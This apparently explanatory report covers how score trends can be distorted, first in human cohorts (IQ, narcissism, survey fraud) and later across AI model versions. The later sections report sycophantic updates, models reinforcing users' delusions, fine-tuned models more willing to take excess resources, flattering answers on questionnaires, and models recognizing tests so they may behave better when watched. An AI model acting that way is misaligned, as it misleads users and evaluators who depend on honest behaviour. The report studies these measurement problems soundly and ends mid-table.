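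Gonthier and colleagues also report that subtests that depend more on culture declined more (r = 0.95). This correlation would be just as high if every subtest had also fallen by some fixed amount, so it doesn't rule out a general decline. The stronger evidence against a general decline is that scores on the other subtests stayed constant.

Some declines remain after such checks. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (2024) covers 19,474 secondary school students and reports a fall of about 5 IQ points per decade on reasoning tasks that met the conditions for comparison. Changed items are therefore a poor explanation for the German result, though they explain much of the French decline.

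### Weaker links between abilities

The correlations between a test's parts can also change. People who do well on one intelligence subtest tend to do well on the others, a pattern researchers call the positive manifold. If these correlations weaken, a total IQ score describes a person's separate abilities less well, even if each subtest still measures the same ability.

*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) presents evidence that IQ subtests have become less closely related. According to Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, the Austrian samples represented the general population and covered up to 19 years. Scores rose on every subtest, while the links between subtests weakened by up to 7 percent. One proposed reason is that people now specialize, developing some abilities more and others less, so some IQ scores can rise while others stall.

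Oberleiter and colleagues then looked for the same weakening among 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. They measured how much of the variation in subtest scores a single general factor explained and found no systematic change.

The sample is too small to contradict the earlier result. If the correlation between two subtests were 0.40, a weakening of 7 percent would lower it to 0.37. With about 100 people in each half of the period, chance would typically make the two correlations differ by about 0.12. Everyone in the sample had also passed a demanding selection process, which narrows the range of ability and can hide changes in how strongly abilities correlate.

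Selection or preparation may also have affected the averages. Verbal arithmetic scores rose by 2.4 IQ points per year between 1992 and 2007, about eight times the usual rate for IQ as a whole. A rise this large is weak evidence of change in the general population.

### Why pooled averages can't test invariance

A cross-temporal meta-analysis normally has only the average total score and the SD from each sample. Adding the model up over all the items gives

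average total = sum of intercepts + (sum of loadings) × average trait

A rise in the average total score could come from a change in the intercepts, the loadings or the trait. Adding more samples doesn't help identify the source, since the intercepts could differ in each sample. The SD doesn't help either, because in this model it depends on the loadings, the spread of the trait and the errors, but not on the intercepts.

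Many papers also report internal consistency, which reflects how strongly the items correlate with each other. Wetzel and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that a test still works the same way. If everyone's answer to an item rises by the same amount, the item's correlations with other items stay the same even though its intercept has changed.

To see how each item moved relative to the others, analysts need the average of every item and the correlations between items for each sample. In the forty-year analysis of NPI scores, Oberleiter and colleagues couldn't test invariance because they had no item-level data. They cite Wetzel's team and one other study as evidence that changed items have little effect on NPI scores. That evidence is reasonable for American students since the 1990s, but weaker for a comparison that starts in 1982 and includes samples from 55 countries.

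Most other trends lack even that much support. Wetzel and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tested invariance in studies of generational change, including those on self-esteem and anxiety. Teams could share item-level data from recent samples, but for the anxiety scores of the 1950s, someone would first have to find out whether any original answer sheets survive.

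## Who takes part: changes in the participant pool

Average scores can change over the decades even if every question keeps its meaning, because different people answer the questions. Psychologists now test fewer college students and more people outside college, many of whom they recruit online. College students have also become a less select group.

### How an average moves when nobody changes

Suppose college students always average 16 points on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) and adults outside college always average 14. If the share of participants from outside college rises from 21 percent in early studies to 54 percent in later ones, the pooled average falls from 15.6 to 14.9, although neither group has changed.

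With any number of groups, the change in the average splits exactly into two sums:

change in average = sum of (change in a group's share × its old average) + sum of (change in a group's average × its new share)

The first sum is the effect of composition and the second is the change within groups. In the example, the first sum is −0.33 × 16 + 0.33 × 14 = −0.66 points and the second is zero. An analyst could also use the new averages in the first sum and the old shares in the second. The total would be the same, but the split between the two sums would differ if some groups had changed more than others.

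### From students to community samples

The shares in the example come from the worldwide NPI data that Oberleiter and colleagues collected, in which 83 of the 390 samples up to 2008 (21 percent) came from outside college, compared with 670 of the 1,231 later ones (54 percent). The gap of 2 points, or about 0.3 SD, is illustrative but plausible, because older people score lower. At the steepest age slope in the study, −0.227 points per year, a community sample ten years older than a student sample would score about 2.3 points lower. With a gap of 0.3 SD, the shift away from students would lower the average by about 0.10 SD.

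The choice of samples greatly affects the estimated decline. On the 40-item form, scores fell by 0.159 points per year across all samples worldwide but by only 0.072 in student samples. Over 41 years, these rates amount to declines of 6.5 and 3.0 points.

The shift away from students probably doesn't explain all of this difference. Among samples that took the 40-item form, the share of non-students rose by 23 percentage points, which would lower the average by about 0.5 points if non-students score 2 points lower than students. If the typical later sample came 15 years after the typical earlier one, the declines implied by the two slopes would differ by 1.3 points. The gap between students and non-students may be larger than 2 points, or non-students' scores may have fallen faster. The growing share of European and Asian samples also contributes to the worldwide figures, but it can't explain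 all of the difference, because the slope was also about twice as steep for all American samples (−0.108) as for American students (−0.053).

Changes in the mix of participants therefore made the worldwide decline look steeper, but a decline remains among students. A separate problem is that the kind of people who are students may also have changed over the period.

### College students became less unusual

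The share of American adults aged 25 or older who had completed four or more years of college rose from 4.6 percent in 1940 to 37.9 percent in 2021. As colleges admitted more of the population, their students' average on any trait that affects who goes to college had to move toward the population's average.

The clearest evidence comes from intelligence tests. Uttl, Violo and Gibson (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, pooled 106 samples with 9,902 American and Canadian undergraduates, covering 1939 to 2022. All took a version of the Wechsler test for adults, whose publishers reset the population's average to 100 whenever they revise it. The Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores, inflates scores on older versions, so the researchers subtracted 0.3 points for each year since the version's release.

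Relative to the general population, the fitted score for American students falls from about 118 in 1939 to 102 in 2022, or 0.2 points per year. The population's scores rose by more than that, so students in 2022 would still have outscored those of 1939 on the same test.

The estimate for the 2010s is uncertain because it comes from only five samples with 425 students in total, 276 of them in one sample. The average IQ for the decade is 102 if the samples are weighted by size and 105 if they are weighted equally. *University Students' Average IQ Has Declined to the Population Average* (Uttl, Sikma and Surjko, 2026) reports averages of 101 and 103 from two large new samples that took different tests, which favors the lower figure.

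The 2024 paper lists every sample, and average scores changed by very different amounts at the colleges that appear more than once. Harvard students averaged 125 in 1944 and just under 123 in 2003, and Florida State students averaged 110 in both 1953 and 2006. The fitted line predicts falls of 10 or 11 points over those periods. But at Michigan State, the average fell from 118 in 1953 to 104 in 1982. A few pairs of small samples can't establish why the national average fell, but they suggest that part of the decline came from growth at less selective colleges.

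The fall in students' average IQ matters for other trends to the extent that the trait is related to intelligence. Between 1952 and 1993, when students' anxiety scores rose by about one SD, the fitted line for IQ falls by 8 points, or 0.5 SD. If anxiety and IQ correlate at −0.2, that fall would raise students' anxiety by only about 0.1 SD. Students also changed in family background and other ways, so this isn't the full effect of college expansion, but the full effect would have to be much larger than 0.1 SD to explain the rise in anxiety.

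### When every group falls and the average doesn't

College expansion also complicates the second sum in the formula. The table shows average IQ by years of schooling in the American samples used to set the test's norms, as reported by Uttl and colleagues.

| Years of schooling | Tested 1976–1980 | Tested 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 96.4 | 86.4 |
| 12 | 100.1 | 96.2 |
| 13–15 | 107.4 | 101.4 |
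| 16 or more | 115.3 | 107.4 |

The average fell in every education group, although the publishers set the average for the whole population to 100 both times. Someone who would have stopped after high school in 1960 might go to college in 1990. This person probably scores above the average for people who stop after high school and below the average for college graduates. Their move from the first group to the second therefore lowers both averages, even though their own score stays the same.

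A "change within groups" can therefore be another change in composition. An analyst who saw only the table might conclude that Americans at every level of education had fallen behind, when much of the change was in who belonged to each level.

### Online workers

In the 2010s, many psychologists began recruiting through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for pay. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?* describes an early shift in the site's workforce from mostly Americans with moderate incomes toward an international group that included many young, well-educated Indians.

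The same study suggests that some workers treated the site as a full-time job. Such workers will see the same well-known tasks repeatedly, which is a problem for any experiment that depends on surprise.

The quality of answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers also fell. In *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues gave the same survey to workers in 2013, 2018, 2019 and 2022 and applied an established method for removing bad data. The share of unusable responses rose from just over 2 percent in 2013 to almost 90 percent in 2022. Chmielewski and Kucker compared four waves of data from before, during and after the summer of 2018. More participants failed validity checks from that summer on, a common personality measure became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out bad responses reduced these problems.

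Many of the bad responses came from people posing as Americans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman and colleagues showed pictures of objects such as an eggplant to workers with a history of poor data. Ninety-six percent gave the Indian English name, in this case "brinjal". The researchers also interviewed suspicious participants by video and found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook, so an account didn't reliably belong to one person.

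These participants tended to answer "yes", perhaps to qualify for more studies. That habit can make answers to opposite statements correlate positively. Kay (2025) describes a sample of 562 workers in which agreement with "I do not sleep well" correlated at 0.54 with agreement with "I sleep soundly".

An increase in careless answers can create a trend in scores, and its direction depends on the test. On the NPI, someone who picks at random between the two statements in each item scores 20 on average. If 10 percent of a sample did this and the rest averaged 15.5, the sample's average would rise by 0.45 points. An increase in such carelessness would therefore have hidden part of the recent fall in NPI scores, not caused it.

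Screening also creates a break in the data. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues compared three samples that completed identical measures, one from before the recruitment company CloudResearch began vetting Mechanical Turk workers and two from after. The scales were more reliable and valid in the later samples. This helps a single study, but a comparison across that date mixes any change in people with the change in who passed the vetting.

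Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), so researchers who repeat an old Mechanical Turk study can no longer draw on the same participant pool.

### AI-generated answers

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete surveys and pass as a human respondent. According to DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a person. His demonstration did not show how often AI agents answer real surveys.

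Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. They chose five detection tests that people rarely fail. One checks for typing that is unnaturally fast or regular, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only software reads. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk.

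Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found much lower rates. The researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. They recruited people with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the rates. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outside researchers test its detection tool.

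Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that Westwood's warnings overstate the danger and mix up different risks. The difference between these risks matters because a person who pastes in one AI-written answer may still answer the rating scales personally. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some of them were probably using AI, but copying or pasting doesn't prove it. People can also fail Zhang's typing test by pasting, so the 41 percent figure isn't a count of AI agents.

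Zhang and colleagues' estimates are more useful because their study includes a comparison with people tested in person, and their data are public. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform, so a researcher who switched from it to Prolific could see scores change for reasons unrelated to time.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, closing about three quarters of the gap, and chance could explain the rest. The distortion would probably be smaller for most questions, because this one was about the behavior the tests are meant to detect.

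AI can affect the spread of scores as well as the average. Rilla and colleagues warn that AI-written answers vary less than people's own. If such answers reduced a sample's SD by 10 percent, the same difference in points would produce a d about 11 percent larger.

### A religious revival that didn't happen

A British survey shows how a faulty participant pool can produce a convincing trend. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on surveys by the polling company YouGov. The share of people aged 18 to 24 who went to church at least monthly had apparently risen from 4 percent in 2018 to 16 percent in 2024, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026).

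The society withdrew the report a year later. Premier Christian News reports that YouGov had failed to switch on systems that remove people who live abroad, take the survey repeatedly or answer too quickly. By the formula, if 4 percent of real respondents go to church monthly and half of the fraudulent ones say they do, fraudulent respondents need to make up only 26 percent of the sample to produce a figure of 16 percent. If all the fraudulent respondents say they go monthly, 12.5 percent is enough.

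The British Social Attitudes survey, which draws addresses at random, found no revival in churchgoing. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that 5 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they went to a Christian service every week in 2018, 3 percent in 2024 and 4 percent in 2025. The published figures imply that monthly attendance in this age group fell from roughly 10 percent in 2018 to 7 percent in 2024.

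The random survey also changed its method. Interviewers visited people at home until 2020, when the survey moved mostly online. NatCen attributes the drop in churchgoing around that time to the pandemic, but people may also claim to attend more often when an interviewer is present. The new method can't explain the absence of a revival since then, because weekly attendance among the young was 3 percent in 2020 and has stayed between 3 and 5 percent.

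### What the remedies leave unsolved

Analysts usually correct for a changing mix by reweighting the data so that each group has the same share in every year. This sets the first sum in the formula to zero, and in the invented NPI example it would correctly show no change. But analysts can only reweight by characteristics that researchers recorded, and they have to rely on what participants said about themselves, so they would give the wrong weight to a worker in India who claims to be a 22-year-old from Leeds.

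The Bible Society faced this limit. In The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, the society says it spent three months questioning YouGov's data, including the weighting and changes in the panel. It had no access to the systems for detecting ineligible respondents and relied on YouGov's assurance that those systems had been working.

Restricting the analysis to one pool, such as students, avoids the need for weights but limits the conclusion to that pool, whose makeup may still change over time, as the IQ data show. Comparing students within one campus is stricter, and it answered the main objection in the narcissism dispute. But a college can change its admissions, and the kinds of students who volunteer for studies can change too. A campus comparison also misses the effect of new colleges opening for people who would not have gone to college in the past.

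Researchers could make future comparisons easier by recording where they recruited, what they paid, how they screened people and how many they excluded. These records would show where to look for a break in the data, though they wouldn't correct for it. When a team changes platforms, it can also use the old and new ones side by side for a while to measure the gap directly, although this is no longer possible for Mechanical Turk.

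Sometimes an analyst shouldn't adjust for changes in the makeup of the sample. A professor deciding how to teach faces different students whether young people changed or colleges admitted different people. The distinction matters a great deal, though, for a claim about a whole generation.

Even then, adjusting for education can remove a real change. Suppose college makes people 0.4 SD more independent, and the share of graduates rises from 5 to 38 percent. The population becomes 0.13 SD more independent, but an analyst who holds the share of graduates constant will find no change. If college had no effect and independent people were just more likely to attend, higher enrollment would not change the population's average. A sample of students or graduates alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to test people who never went to college.

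## The same tests given to successive AI models

Researchers also give the same tests to successive versions of AI models. Scores clearly differ between releases, and some newer models score worse than older ones. Scores can also change because a company alters a model on its servers without renaming it, or because a model doesn't answer the same way every time. The evidence for unannounced changes is mixed. OpenAI has acknowledged one, but a technical fault may explain another apparent change.

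### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including math problems, coding, medical exam questions and opinion surveys. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

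Critics objected that the study had mistaken a change in the format of the answers for a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues' explanation partly supports this objection. The June version of GPT-4 was less likely to work through a problem step by step when prompted to, which accounts for some of the fall. A model can also score 50 percent by giving the same answer every time if half the numbers are prime. The June version's score of 51 percent therefore doesn't show that it would have failed if it had worked through the steps.

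Automatic scoring can cause similar problems. If a scoring program runs the code a model writes without cleaning it up first, working code fails when a newer version of the model puts formatting marks around it. This violates measurement invariance, because two equally able versions get different scores.

The objection concerns what the scores mean, but GPT-4's behavior did change between March and June, and anyone whose software relied on its answers got different ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions and that this was a common factor behind many of the changes.

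### Asking the same model twice

To recognize a real change, researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word and give identical answers to identical prompts.

A model given the same prompt repeatedly often gives different answers, even at temperature zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each of 125 prompts to two models 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI hosts, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, which ran locally. Over 30 runs, that is about seven different answers for GPT-4o mini and three for Llama. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.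 But Nicholson compared only the wording, so harmless rephrasing counts as variation in these figures.

Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives a better idea of how much the decisions themselves vary. The study put 20 moral dilemmas in many phrasings to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for a total of 1.35 million trials at a temperature of 1. Huang later repeated thousands of the prompts, unchanged, on three of the models.

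| Model | Time between the two runs | Pairs of answers | Same answer both times | Change in average stance (scale from −1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed one answer in seven, but the changes went in both directions and canceled out. They were no more common after two weeks (14 percent) than after three days (17 percent, from only 126 pairs), which suggests they were due to chance rather than a gradual change in the model. Comparing averages therefore avoids the mistake of treating these changed answers as evidence that the model itself had changed.

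*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a formal check called the null test. The same model answers every question twice, in two independent samples. The true difference between the samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. One set of questions asks whether the model would take more resources than its task needs. A separate AI model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and only a clear refusal of the extra resources counts as aligned.

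Kaplan ran the test on 40 configurations of two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 30 questions, each phrased six ways. The share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as many as would be expected by chance.

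The noise also determines the smallest change that the test can reliably detect. Kaplan sets this at 2.8 standard errors, since a change of that size has an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, because nearly all its answers were then aligned. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so lowering the limit from 10.8 points to 5 takes about 140 questions (30 × (10.8 / 5)²).

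Detecting a change in rare misbehavior requires much more data. An evaluator needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to tell a rate of 0.4 percent from a rate of 0.9 percent.

Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues also checked how often the same version gave inconsistent answers, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. Both are far too small to explain a fall of 33 points. The fall on prime numbers was a real change in GPT-4's answers, whether or not the model's ability changed.

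### Changes behind one name

Most people use large models through a company's servers, and the company can change which version a name refers to. OpenAI said in its documentation that the name gpt-3.5-turbo would move to the latest version. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracked that model by sending it the same 1,000 questions three times a day. Because differences within a day show random variation, larger differences between days suggest that the model changed.

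OpenAI has acknowledged one change of this kind. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*).

Kirgis and colleagues found signs of another change in ChatGPT-5. They began conversations with 14 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracies and signs of mania, and another AI model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In conversations from mid-August 2025, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior about ten to one. In early October, when the model still had the same name in OpenAI's API (its interface for programmers), helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by about as much.

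Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample, and the August conversations came from an earlier project, SpiralBench. But both projects also tested ChatGPT-4o, and its results stayed about the same, so a difference in procedure could explain the change only if it affected one model and not the other. OpenAI says the name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so a change of version is the most natural explanation.

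The size of the reversal is less certain. When two research assistants graded the October conversations, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by only about 2.6 to one. Only GPT-5 graded the August conversations, so the same check isn't possible for them.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a change under a model name that includes a date, even though such a name is supposed to refer to one fixed version. In the experiment, a program tries 11 ways of answering and gradually favors those that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, prefers. Liu measured how much earlier training on text tasks altered the preferences that the program learned on visual tasks. The effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing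 it.

Other results in the paper make this doubtful. On June 27, the model with the same dated name again gave values of about 1 when accessed through a different service. The exact zeros are also suspicious. The program chooses its strategies partly at random and adjusts its preferences after every verdict, so two rounds of training should almost never end with identical preferences unless the program received no usable verdicts and never adjusted anything. A fault in Liu's program, or in the intermediary that connected it to GPT-4o, is at least as likely as a change in the model.

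Huang also reports changed behavior under an unchanged model name, but couldn't identify the cause. Kirgis and colleagues list several things that can make the same underlying model behave differently, including further training, new hidden instructions, compressed weights and safety filters. Outsiders can rarely tell which is responsible, because any of these would show up only as different answers.

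### From one release to the next

Researchers can avoid unannounced changes to a model by downloading its weights, the numbers that training produces, and running it themselves. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Moving Target* with 12 models, three successive generations from each of four families. Each model took five tests, covering truthfulness, social bias, stereotypes, toxic language and the refusal of unsafe requests. Each test had 200 questions, each asked in three prompt formats, for a total of about 36,000 answers.

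Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, and they fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons. The table summarizes the paper's scores by family.

| Family | Average change, ignoring direction | Comparisons in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.3 points | 7 of 10 |
| Yi | 8.6 points | 3 of 10 |
| Gemma | 8.3 points | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | 4 of 10 |

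Three of the eight generation changes also brought a larger model, but the increase in size explains little of the change in scores. Scores changed by an average of 7.7 points when the size stayed the same and 8.5 points when it grew.

Fan and colleagues compared the observed average change of 8 points with a simple chance model, which gives all three generations of a family the same probability of a correct answer and draws each answer at random. This model produces an average change of 2.2 points, but it treats the three prompt formats as independent evidence although they contain the same 200 questions. If the formats count as one, chance would produce a change of about 4 points, half of what was observed. Using the same questions for every generation, however, makes differences due to chance smaller.

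The evidence for any single change is weaker than for the average change. If the three formats count as one, a score has to change by about 9.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Nine of the 40 changes are that large, compared with about two expected by chance.

Some of the largest changes may again come from the format of the answers. The third generation of Qwen scored 24.7 percent on the truthfulness test, down from 51.3 percent for the second, and its social bias score fell by 22 points. On both tests, a program looks for the letter of the chosen option, and the models could write only 64 tokens, or word fragments. A model that begins with a long explanation might reach that limit before giving its answer. Fan and colleagues didn't keep the individual answers, so checking this would require running the models again. Without the Qwen family, the average change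 would still be 6.9 points.

The Qwen scores also show why testing every generation matters. The social bias score rose by 24 points and then fell by 22, so comparing only the first and third generations would have shown a rise of 2 points.

The results apply to small models with at most 12 billion parameters. Four of the five tests were altered, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones.

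How much two releases of a hosted model differ can depend on how researchers access them. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the API and on the ChatGPT website, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method. On the website, the human graders' average score for harmful behavior was 7.4 for ChatGPT-4o and 2.3 for ChatGPT-5. Through the API, which most researchers use, the scores were 12.7 and 2.0, so the improvement appeared about twice as large as on the website. The average score for helpful behavior on the website rose from 2.4 to 3.2, a difference that chance could easily explain.

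An improvement on one measure can also hide a new problem. A model that says it approves of an action should also say it does not oppose it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions most of the time. On a scale from −1 to +1, Huang puts this bias toward "no" at −0.91, and the newer Sonnet 5 scores +0.07. An evaluator who used only these questions would conclude that Anthropic had nearly fixed the problem.

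Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order. Sonnet 5 now tended to affirm whichever position the question mentioned (+0.26), while Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear tendency (+0.04). This result may depend on the wording, because the same tendency in GPT-5.6 Luna shrank from 0.42 to 0.13 when Huang phrased the reversed questions differently.

Researchers have also followed moral and political values across releases. According to Kaplan, M. Z. Naser traced changes in moral values across versions of 14 models in 2026, but didn't state how small a change the test could detect. *"Turning right"?* used more than 3,000 runs of a political questionnaire on several versions of ChatGPT. All the versions were on the libertarian left, but newer ones scored significantly further to the right. With that many runs, however, even a small shift could be statistically significant.

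### The same weights with and without reasoning

A precise test can still miss a change if researchers use only one setting. Kaplan showed this by creating changes of known strength in copies of Qwen3.5-9B. Each copy received further training on 6,000 medical questions, with a different share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows how much less often each copy gave aligned answers to the questions about self-interest than a copy trained only on correct advice.

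| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75 percent harmful answers seemed unchanged. With reasoning off, the same copy gave aligned answers far less often. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5. Reasoning pushes almost all answers toward the aligned end of the scale, which leaves little room for differences, but Kaplan argues that this can't account for a gap as large as 30 points. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, dropped by 19 points when trained on the same share of harmful answers.

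These results are further reason to doubt that GPT-4's accuracy fell because it lost ability, since the same weights can score very differently depending on how much the model reasons before answering. They also suggest that a company could change a hosted model's behavior considerably just by shortening its reasoning to save money.

A change in one kind of behavior can also barely show in the overall score. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behavior, the copy trained only on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall, which could be due to chance, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

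Even training on correct medical advice lowered the share of harmful requests that the models refused, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen without reasoning. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, so the figures are rough. They suggest that an update made for an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's refusals, but Kaplan tested only these two small models and no updates by the companies that host them.

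## Which lessons carry over from human cohorts to model versions

Most checks that researchers apply to trends in people's scores also apply to model versions. A test can work differently for each version, and studies rarely test the same models under the same settings. But evaluators of AI models have a large advantage over psychologists because they can often rerun an old version.

### Running an old version again

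A model's test date equals its release date plus the time since its release, just as a person's test year equals their birth year plus their age. So for models, as for people, scores alone can't separate the linear effects of these three variables.

A model's saved weights don't change after release, so an evaluator has a much better reason than a psychologist to assume that age has no effect. Under that assumption, if the evaluator gives the old and new versions the same test on the same day, any difference in scores beyond chance reflects a difference between the versions. A psychologist can't compare the students of 1982 with today's students this way, because the 1982 students are now in their sixties.

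The assumption can still fail. A model's answers about current events become less accurate as the world changes, even though its weights stay the same. An old version may also do badly with tools designed for newer ones.

If a company hosts the only copy of a model and changes or retires it, researchers can regrade the answers they saved but can't ask the original version new questions. Even with saved weights, results aren't perfectly repeatable. Kaplan found that scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, so it is safest to run both versions on the same instance.

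### Tests that change with the model

Test questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models. Psychology students who read about Asch's experiment pose a similar problem, but a model's training data may include the correct answers as well. Scores then rise from one version to the next without any gain in ability.

Refusals can also distort a comparison. Suppose an old version answers 100 questions and lies in 20 answers, while a new version declines 40 of the questions and lies in 12 of its 60 answers. The share of questions that get a lie falls from 20 to 12 percent, but the share of answers that are lies stays at 20 percent. An evaluator who reports only one of these figures hides either the drop in lies or the reason for it. The scoring of unreadable answers also affects the result. When Fan and colleagues counted them as wrong, the average change between generations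 of open models grew from 8.0 to 8.9 points.

If an AI model grades the answers, an update to the grader can change the scores too. Kaplan argues that using the same grader for both versions mostly avoids this problem because its biases cancel out. But only biases that affect both versions equally cancel out. For example, a grader that gives longer answers higher scores will still favor a new version that writes more.

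### Human questionnaires given to models

Measurement invariance between people and models clearly fails for some personality questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Some items describe the trait ("I worry about things") and others its opposite ("I keep my cool"). On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, the two kinds of items separate the trait from a habit of agreeing:

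trait = 3 + (average on trait items − average on opposite items) / 2

agreement bias = (average on trait items + average on opposite items) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the worry items and 3.8 on the calm ones. Its trait score is 3.2, close to the middle, and its agreement bias is 1.0. An evaluator who used only the worry items would record 4.2 and describe the model as anxious.

People who agreed more with the worry items agreed less with the calm ones (a correlation of −0.82), but models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other (+0.68). Across five traits, response bias explained 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of those between people. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones, but still present. A more capable version could therefore score differently just because its bias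 is smaller.

Oppositely worded items don't reveal a habit of giving flattering answers, because a model with that habit rejects "I worry about things" and accepts "I keep my cool", just as a calm person would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found this habit in several model families, and it was stronger in larger and more recent models. The study covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so it can't show whether the increase has continued in later ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found that the habit persists, with a large effect across nine models on rating scales. The effect was substantially smaller when the models chose between equally flattering statements.

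Other work supports the doubts about giving human questionnaires to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts that major models refused to answer nearly 30 percent of the time on standard human scales, and that their answers didn't group into the usual five personality traits. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a single dimension accounted for 47 percent of the differences between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. That is a large share for questionnaires about different traits, though we can't tell from the percentage what the questionnaires have in common.

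*Position* (2025) urges researchers to develop tests specifically for AI and argues that they must test for invariance between humans and models before reading a model's score as a human trait. Comparing two versions requires only that the test work the same way for both. Even that can fail, as it did when Huang found different answer biases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.

### Models that recognize a test

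A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
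|---|---|---|
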